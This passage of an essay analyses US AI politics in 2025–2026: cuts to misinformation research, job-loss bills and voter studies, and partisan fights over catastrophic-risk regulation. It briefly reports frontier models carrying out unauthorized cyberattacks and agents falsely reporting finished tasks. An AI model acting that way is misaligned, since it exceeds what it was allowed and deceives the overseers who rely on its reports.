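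Diversity grants accounted for far more of the cancellations. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, claimed that 402 DEI grants worth $233 million had been cancelled. That would be 93% of the grants and 71% of the money in Nextgov/FCW's totals.

DOGE may have applied its label loosely, and a single word could put a grant at risk. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder had thought her grant for teaching people about AI was completely safe, but it was cancelled. She received no official explanation, but told the Times that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary might be to blame (Zimmer and Miller, 2025). Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled grant on immune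 cells in the retina that mentioned the cells' "diversity". The reason for its cancellation is also unclear, and the National Science Foundation says it has no list of forbidden words.

Later totals are larger but harder to compare. Griffin (2026) gives a cumulative count in *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion*, published on the blog of Granted, which sells grant-writing software. Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled grants, instead estimates the money researchers lost.

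| Source | What it counted | Grants | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov/FCW, April 2025 | First wave | About 430 | 328 |
| DOGE, April 2025 | Grants it classed as DEI | 402 | 233 |
| Griffin, April 2026 | All cancelled grants over about a year | 1,752 | About 1,400 |
| Grant Witness, March 2026 | Lost funding | Not given | 693 |
| Grant Witness, June 2026 | Unspent money on grants still cancelled | Not given | 762 |

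Griffin's total is probably higher than the Grant Witness figures because it includes money that researchers had already spent. The rise between March and June is mostly due to a new method. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) explains that the project now measures each loss as of when the agency first disrupted the grant.

In Griffin's breakdown by department, education programmes lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 worth $91 million. These figures don't show misinformation research's final share of the cuts. Even a small share could seriously damage a small field, but measuring the damage would require knowing how many misinformation grants were active before April 2025.

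### What courts and Congress restored

In June 2025, a federal court in California ordered the agency to reinstate awards it had ended by form letter, and the agency restored 114 awards. The order covered only researchers at the University of California, so misinformation researchers elsewhere could not use it to recover their grants. A year later, $762 million was still outstanding, which suggests that most of the lost money never returned.

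The White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget to $3.9 billion, but Granted (2026) reports that Congress approved $8.75 billion in January 2026, only 3.4% less than in 2024. Officials still chose which subjects to fund and how quickly, however, and the agency made far fewer new awards. AAU, an association of research universities, put the number at 2,179 at one point in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in 2021–24.

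Some grant disruption continued for other reasons. Ross (2026) reports in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that the agency suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, claiming that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding.

A general wish for smaller government could explain Reagan's cut to climate research, but it would not explain these cuts, because the agency said it would not fund misinformation research while naming AI as a priority. Officials also stated the political reason themselves. The amount of funding that misinformation research lost is much less certain than the motive.

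### Visas

The administration also pressured researchers directly. In 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, sued, arguing that the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation. The court noted in *CITR v Rubio* (2026) that the department had used the policy to bar or seek to remove people from the country, including leaders of the coalition's member organizations.

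Ars Technica's *Judge: Trump can't deport researchers just for working in content moderation* (2026) explains that the policy on its face only authorizes immigration investigations. Judge James Boasberg nevertheless concluded that it discriminated against one side of a public debate, and suspended it on 14 July 2026 while the case continued. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *CITR v. Rubio* (2026), a case page from the plaintiff's lawyers, lists a further dispute over the order's scope. A threat of deportation could deter a foreign doctoral student from studying misinformation even if a private foundation offered to fund the work.

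### Research under other names

Research on how AI misleads or influences people continued after the cuts, often without the word "misinformation". "Persuasion" is one common term. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (Moody, 2026) describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed minds more reliably than human experts did and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers.

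*Slant* is another such term. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the chatbot about the election with its memory of past conversations switched on and then off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The results are preliminary, and two AI models graded the answers. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

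These examples don't prove that researchers changed their vocabulary to protect themselves. Persuasion and slant are subjects in their own right, and some researchers kept using the word "misinformation". Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written articles and chatbots could prepare voters to resist "election misinformation". They surveyed the voters in late 2024, before the cuts, so the paper may be weak evidence of what researchers could start in 2026. WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026) covers research on false answers from chatbots, which could equally be called factual errors.

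A different name did not always protect the work. AI companies report openly on "influence operations", which usually means covert campaigns to sway opinion, often by foreign governments. Yet DiResta notes that the administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department centre that dealt with foreign propaganda.

Ten days after the agency began cancelling grants, some of them for deepfake detection, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement is a much stronger power over online content than a university's right to send a platform a file. Some digital rights groups warned that people could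 abuse it to remove lawful posts, much as Republicans had warned about misinformation research. The law passed easily because the images have identifiable victims and nobody has to decide which side of a political argument is right.

### Judging AI by the party that uses it

Seulki Lee-Geiller, a researcher at the University at Albany, studied how campaigns' use of AI affects voters' belief that an election is fair. The university's *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026) reports that voters' perceptions depend on which party they believe is using the technology. Lee-Geiller's earlier preprint, *AI Use in Election Campaigns Alters Voter Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* (2024), attributes the effect to partisan bias. If voters excuse their own side, they may widely agree that fake campaign material is harmful and still disagree about particular fakes.

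Factors other than party also influence how people view AI-made campaign material. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans during the 2024 election and another 1,000 afterwards. People who thought they had seen more of this material had less confidence in the election results, though people who already distrusted elections may have suspected more fakes. People who distrusted the news media were more tolerant of the material, and those who knew more about technology were less tolerant.

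### The effect on alignment research

The grant cuts mainly threatened research on how false claims spread among people, how the public can recognize them, and how to detect fakes. Alignment research on honesty and deception instead examines whether a model tells its user what it has reason to believe and whether it hides what it is doing. The National Science Foundation's rule concerns American citizens' right to free speech, so it doesn't cover research on problems such as an agent falsely reporting that it finished a task. Trump's order on "woke AI" even requires truthful answers from the models that agencies buy. Frontier labs also pay for much of this research, so it depends less on federal grants.

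Research on how chatbots manipulate users is more exposed, because testing whether a chatbot can change someone's vote is hard to separate from politics. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots repeat false claims about voting could describe the project as a study of misinformation or of factual accuracy. The second description is now safer in a federal grant application. The administration has also called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risks, which gives companies a similar reason to prefer the term "accuracy".

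## Job loss: a shared fear with different remedies

Republicans in Congress attacked research on misinformation, but some of them want more research on AI and jobs. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and two other Republicans and two Democrats cosponsor it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

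Many voters in both parties fear that AI will eliminate jobs, though Democrats are more worried. The figures in the title of Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Politicians disagree more than voters do, because one party proposes most of the expensive remedies.

### What Democrats propose

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade (Chueri and Törnberg, *Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026). That month he also made his case to conservatives in a Fox News article, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*.

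His later proposals concern who controls the technology and who gains from it. With Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that he also wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, these companies would hand over 50% of their stock in a one-time tax, and a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would pay out 5% of its value a year, initially more than $1,000 per person. One of the fund's seven commissioners would be an expert in AI safety. *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sanders and Representative Mark Takano proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

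Other Democrats put more weight on helping people who lose their jobs:

- In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a tax on large AI companies, based on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens (units of text) they sell, whichever is higher. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and that the tax rate would go up if unemployment rose.
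- In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. The presidents of the Teamsters and of a large teachers' union endorse it in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).
- In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the jobless rate reaches 8.5%. It would also give people displaced by technology up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, as Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports. All three of Wyden's co-sponsors are Democrats.

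None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber, and any that haven't become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to succeed in a committee that Republicans controlled. The Democrats' victory in the midterms improves its chances, since Wyden is the senior Democrat on that committee and in line to chair it. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

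The PREPARE Act is the bill most likely to become law with support from both parties, because it mostly collects information. State legislators in both parties were also willing to accept light measures such as a duty to notify people. Training is another area of overlap. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many of the recent bills would set up training programmes.

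### Republicans and the company leaders

Trump and the technology investors allied with him talk mainly about growth and competition with China. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, which puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Senator Josh Hawley is the best-known Republican dissenter. Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), a local blog post, quotes his Free Press essay. Hawley argues that AI can help or harm working people depending on choices made now, and that the country cannot leave those choices to venture capitalists and engineers. Much of this is close to Sanders's position. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that after Republicans lost heavily in the November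 midterms, Hawley urged his party's senators to act before their majority expired. His plans included a data centre moratorium, a remedy on which he is closer to Sanders than to Trump.

Electoral incentives may leave Hawley in the minority among Republicans. Leicht points out that AI most threatens white-collar and junior jobs, whose holders tend to be urban and young. Democratic voters are therefore more exposed, which gives Democratic politicians more reason than Republicans to campaign on job loss. Leicht is unsure how much this matters, because anxiety about losing work usually influences voters more than actual losses do, and that anxiety may not closely match exposure.

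Some of the most alarming forecasts come from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Casar's announcement cites Amodei's warnings to justify taxing companies such as Anthropic. Companies have also proposed remedies that resemble the left's. The summary of the wealth fund bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic supporting public funds that hold a stake in AI, though neither quotation endorses a 50% tax on their stock.

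Witnesses at a July hearing on the PREPARE Act were much less alarmed. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told senators that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. She said the data on young workers in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. Politicians are therefore choosing remedies for job losses that mostly have not happened yet, so they can emphasize whichever forecast suits their party.

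### What parties say in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg studied the same question in the United States and other countries. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words related to AI and automation found 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check each candidate in its original language and keep those that connected AI with work. This left 5,317 speeches, or about 0.35% of the total.

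The model labelled each of these speeches as describing a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both. It also recorded what the speaker wanted done, without information about the speaker's party. To check the labels, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The model's labels matched the researcher's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and nearly as well on the finer labels.

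| Response | What it includes | Share of mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, support for firms that adopt AI, public AI strategies | 55.2 |
| Regulation and restriction | Workers' rights over algorithms, safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8 |
| Training | Reskilling, education, AI literacy | 20.6 |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3 |

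Political economists had expected compensation to be much more prominent, because most research on automation assumes that politics begins once workers have lost out. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties are instead arguing over whether to speed up the technology or restrain it. The figure for restriction needs care, though, because a further analysis of what speakers meant found that only 27.2% of restriction mentions concerned protecting workers against displacement, while 36.1% concerned copyright, the media and creative work.

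Parties talk about AI and work at similar rates but differ on whether AI is a threat or an opportunity and on how to respond. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat, and fewer than one in three mentioned an opportunity. The radical left mainly favoured restriction. Greens also leaned towards threat but split evenly between restriction and enablement. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally and, on balance, favoured enablement. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right each mentioned opportunity in roughly 80–86% of such speeches and threat in about a third, and mainly favoured enablement. Training was about equally common as a response in every party family.

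Parties in government were more optimistic than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. Some of the Democrats' current alarm may therefore come from being out of power, and a Democratic president might sound more like Trump on jobs.

The study fits the recent American debate only loosely. It covers only the lower house of two-chamber parliaments, so it leaves out Senate speeches by Sanders and Hawley. The American speeches it does include lean strongly towards opportunity. It also ends in April 2026, before Casar, Kelly and Wyden introduced their bills. Wyden's longer benefits and Sanders's shorter week are both forms of compensation, which almost nobody in the 33 parliaments was proposing. If American unemployment rises, the share proposing it could grow quickly.

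### Why the radical right's position is surprising

Several studies have linked automation to votes for the radical right. In one that Chueri and Törnberg cite, people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots became more likely to support radical right parties. Yet these parties sound like mainstream conservatives when they discuss AI and jobs, even though they seem to have good reason to attack AI as a threat to workers.

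Chueri and Törnberg's explanation is that parties fit a new issue into arguments they already use. The radical right already talks about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, so promoting AI comes easily to it, but defending workers' rights against employers does not. Earlier research reviewed in *AI labor politics* helps explain why voters tolerate this. It links robots to support for the far right and economic nationalism but finds no "rage against the machine". A worker who loses a job to a robot may blame immigration or trade, and a party can win that worker's vote without mentioning robots.

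Hawley, a right-wing populist, has taken the other approach. His party's voters have given him some political freedom to do so, since most Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast.

### Do arguments about jobs divide voters?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when politicians take up the subject. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who promised to promote AI and automation, to protect workers from them, or to do both. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions matching the statements.

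In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed those shares by a few percentage points:

| Statement | Wanting intervention (points) | Willing to sign any petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Policy views moved in the direction each politician argued for. But the optimistic statement made people less likely to sign the pessimistic petition, the balanced statement made them less likely to sign the optimistic one, and neither increased signatures for its own side. Among people still willing to sign a petition, both statements raised the share choosing the balanced one. The arguments mostly weakened people's earlier beliefs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a central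 issue, which may be another reason populist parties have not taken it up.

This result is narrower than the common summary that politicizing AI reduces engagement. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what Sanders says, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later. Only around 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, so most of the evidence is about intentions.

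The statements' effects did not differ significantly by people's political ideology, which is the most relevant finding for the view that partisan sorting is inevitable. It is good evidence that the subject of AI and jobs does not sort voters by itself. However, the fictitious politician had no party, and on climate and vaccines, people reacted to which side a message came from. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about what voters will do once they associate a token tax with Democrats.

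There are signs that sorting has begun. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel to track how likely workers thought they were to be displaced. Democrats and Republicans gave statistically indistinguishable answers through 2025, but a 4.2-point gap had opened by early 2026. Differences in education and occupation explain why Democrats use AI more at work, but they did not explain away the new gap in perceived risk. The gap is small, and one quarter's figures could be a blip.

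Beliefs about the wider economy were linked to party earlier. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues. The researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and used a statistical method to group them by their patterns of answers. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) names the four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" do not know.

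People who saw AI as a threat preferred restrictions that delay or prevent job losses. Optimists preferred adaptation, such as retraining and education. These beliefs matched existing party divisions and predicted how people voted. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit the division, a more pessimistic reading than Battiston's.

Either party could offer its own restrictions to protect workers who fear losing their jobs. According to Magistro, Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes and heavy AI regulation, which resemble Sanders's positions, and also limits on immigration, which are closer to Trump's. The survey covers only 2023, but Magistro and two colleagues now have a two-year grant from the Russell Sage Foundation to track these beliefs over time.

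### Is job loss an alignment problem?

Suppose a company replaces its junior accountants with an AI agent that does their work accurately and honestly. The agent does what its developer and user intend, so it is aligned by the usual definition, but the accountants are still out of work. Most job loss from AI would come from systems that work well. Better alignment might speed up job loss, because employers will hand more tasks to systems they trust.

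One argument for counting job loss as an alignment problem is that replacing workers is partly a design choice. Developers can build a tool that needs a skilled person or an agent that does the whole job. Chueri and Törnberg draw on a long line of scholarship holding that the same technology can displace workers or assist them, depending on how people adopt and govern it. On this view, a system that serves its owner but harms most people is misaligned with society. But this definition also covers tax and labour law, where machine learning expertise is of little use.

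A narrower argument is that people whose work nobody needs have less leverage over governments and companies, and could lose control of their future even if every AI system follows its instructions. That possibility deserves attention from people who worry about loss of control, but studying it takes knowledge of institutions and bargaining more than skill in training or inspecting models.

Economists and political scientists do most of the research on AI and jobs, including every study described above. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policy proposals on the subject and employ economists who study how people use their models. Alignment researchers rarely work on it, though nobody seems to have counted. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, advises listening to economists, not computer scientists, about the economy. It also considers fears about automation vastly overstated, which gives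 it a reason to prefer economists, who are less worried than computer scientists.

Subject matter explains this division of labour better than politics does. Economists were measuring the effects of automation well before anyone detected a partisan gap in fear of AI, and they have the wage and hiring data needed to study it. Research on job loss also hasn't faced a campaign like the one against misinformation research. Senators from both parties are asking for more evidence, and a private foundation is paying for some of it. If alignment researchers were avoiding job loss because it had become a Democratic cause, we would expect them to have worked on it more when the parties agreed, and there is no sign that they did.

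Politics could still affect the research through the data it depends on. Erika McEntarfer, who supports Kelly's bill, headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until Trump dismissed her in August 2025, after the bureau published weak employment figures. Economists cannot easily make up for missing or distrusted official statistics. The PREPARE Act could instead improve the available data by letting the Labor Department hire AI experts and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate. That work is much closer to what technical AI researchers already do when they test a model's abilities.

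## Catastrophic risk: from a concern without a party to a dispute between them

Scientists and technology executives were the first to warn that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and for several years neither American party adopted the warning. Politicians who argued about it often did so with members of their own party. By the autumn of 2026, the president was calling the warnings a hoax, and Democratic leaders in Congress wanted urgent action.

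### Splits within the parties

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no law, so politicians didn't have to take sides on a remedy. That September two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, jointly proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop the most powerful models.

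President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave catastrophic risk from AI its first clear link to a party. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share their safety test results. The same order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the parts on discrimination much better than the reporting rule, but revoking the order removed both. Trump might have dropped the reporting rule anyway, since he also objected to regulation in general.

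California's SB 1047 set Democrats against each other. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Both chambers passed it that August by about three to one. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He objected that it covered the largest models even when nobody used them for anything risky, but left out smaller ones that could be just as dangerous.

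The industry split too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic decided after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Voters looking to elites for a cue would have found prominent Democrats on both sides and Musk, one of Trump's biggest donors, in favour.

### State laws after the veto

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but leaves out the audits. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements.

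Illinois has since brought audits back. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman and one of the Democrats' leading voices on AI, describes the state's law as the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier labs. She adds that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with the labs.

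Democrats govern all three states, but this is weak evidence of sorting. Many of the labs are in California, so the state would probably have acted early whichever party ran it.

Republicans in Washington tried to stop such laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Senators were less united than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill, and when that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states.

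### September 2026

The national argument began when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A second Anthropic researcher also warned of extinction. On the weekend of 12 September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and coordinated international guardrails (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). Leaders at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, also called for a slower pace. AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday.

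In Ireland that Sunday, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). A week later he was still assuring people that robots would not attack them any time soon.

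Trump's allies attacked the companies' motives. David Sacks, his former AI czar, told the labs to slow down if they thought the technology was moving too fast, and not to use Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Vice President JD Vance said the executives' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks that the labs could slow down without Congress, and he rejected an emergency moratorium. But he said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs.

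Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting to discuss a response, and Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause the development of advanced AI and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan committee with subpoena power. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to allow federal safety reviews of its models.

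Some conservatives saw more unity than that. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, wrote that Democrats had marched "in lockstep" behind the labs' leaders. She was roughly right that the two groups agreed on the need for action, but the labs' leaders had not asked for prison sentences or a ban.

### Republicans who wanted limits

Several Republicans did not follow Trump. Hawley was investigating what he called AI's existential risk. A year earlier, he had joined Blumenthal on a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to government testing. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

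Rogers lost in November to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had called for an independent agency to police AI companies. Both candidates wanted some restraints on AI, so the result is weak evidence of which party Michigan voters prefer on the issue.

The most consequential exception was John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. He was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care", a legal obligation on developers to take reasonable precautions. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary could demand proof of this and send government auditors to test models. The negotiators were also considering letting the government block a dangerous model through the federal courts, where the company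 could contest the decision. The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said senators might introduce the bill within about a week. The Republican-led Congress had not passed any such restrictions by the November elections. Nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant, and Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules. Even so, the Senate's top Republican spent September negotiating government testing of AI models while Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

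In the House, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had already introduced the FRONTIER Act over the summer, which would set safety and transparency requirements for developers. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) counts Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the unlikely allies produced by the backlash against AI. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), published in a conservative magazine, argues that a political response to AI is increasingly urgent.

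### The White House accord and a new name for AI

The summit Johnson wanted took place on 29 September. Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). The companies promised to maintain internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows that turning these steps into law over time might make sense.

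Republicans and company leaders interpreted it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Trump also changed the government's term for the technology. He told the United Nations on 22 September that US documents would call it "super intelligence", and a week later he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" in official usage. The order binds only federal agencies, but Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, reported on 9 October that Trump had called people who use the old term "the enemy". The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), reported that he said on 29 November that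 the new term would be mandatory in the United States. He has asked Congress to write it into law.

If Trump's supporters adopt his term, a person's choice of words could reveal their party before they express any view about risk. The term also makes the debate harder to follow, because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning a future technology that could escape human control, while Trump uses nearly the same word for chatbots already in use. Pollsters who ask about "superintelligence" will need to define it.

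### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for independent testing of advanced models and for rules on when companies are liable for harm. Casar wants executives to testify under oath. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, hopes to chair the House Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations" that foster innovation. In October she and other senior Democrats asked five companies to report cases of their AI acting in ways its designers did not intend.

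Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest labs and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. Under the new version, the government could order a company to fix a problem, or could pause a model if the developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Sanders has gone further and declared AI a national emergency, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

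A veto remains the main obstacle, since overriding one would take Republican votes. In September Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won Congress. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, was more optimistic after the election. He told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. The Senate talks suggest that some Republicans would vote for testing, but there is no similar sign that any would vote for a ban.

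### The argument for binding rules

Governments usually regulate a product after it has hurt people, but nobody could correct the mistake after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. So advocates of binding rules want tests before release rather than lawsuits later, and are unpersuaded by Trump's point that existing law already lets the government prosecute companies.

They also argue that competition prevents the companies from solving the problem alone. A lab that slows down loses customers and investors to its rivals, who may build the dangerous system anyway. A rule that binds every lab removes that disadvantage.

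The evidence of danger has become more concrete. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) notes that frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Those attacks are good evidence that developers don't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, which would take far greater capabilities and the failure of many other defences.

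Some of those giving the warning work in the industry. Anthropic even told investors, in a leaked share prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is an odd statement in a document meant to attract investment, although companies list remote risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Vance worries that large AI companies could use regulation to shut out smaller competitors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). A trillion-dollar company can easily pay for auditors and lawyers that a new company may not be able to afford. Regulators would also depend on the leading labs for expertise, so official safety standards could come to resemble those labs' existing practices. If the government could also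 block models, an established company would have a strong incentive to lobby against a rival's release.

Sacks's challenge is also a test of sincerity, since executives who really feared extinction could stop building. They have some freedom to do so, as OpenAI showed when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. But continuing to build doesn't prove that the fear is fake, because an executive can sincerely believe that the race is dangerous and that quitting it unilaterally would achieve nothing.

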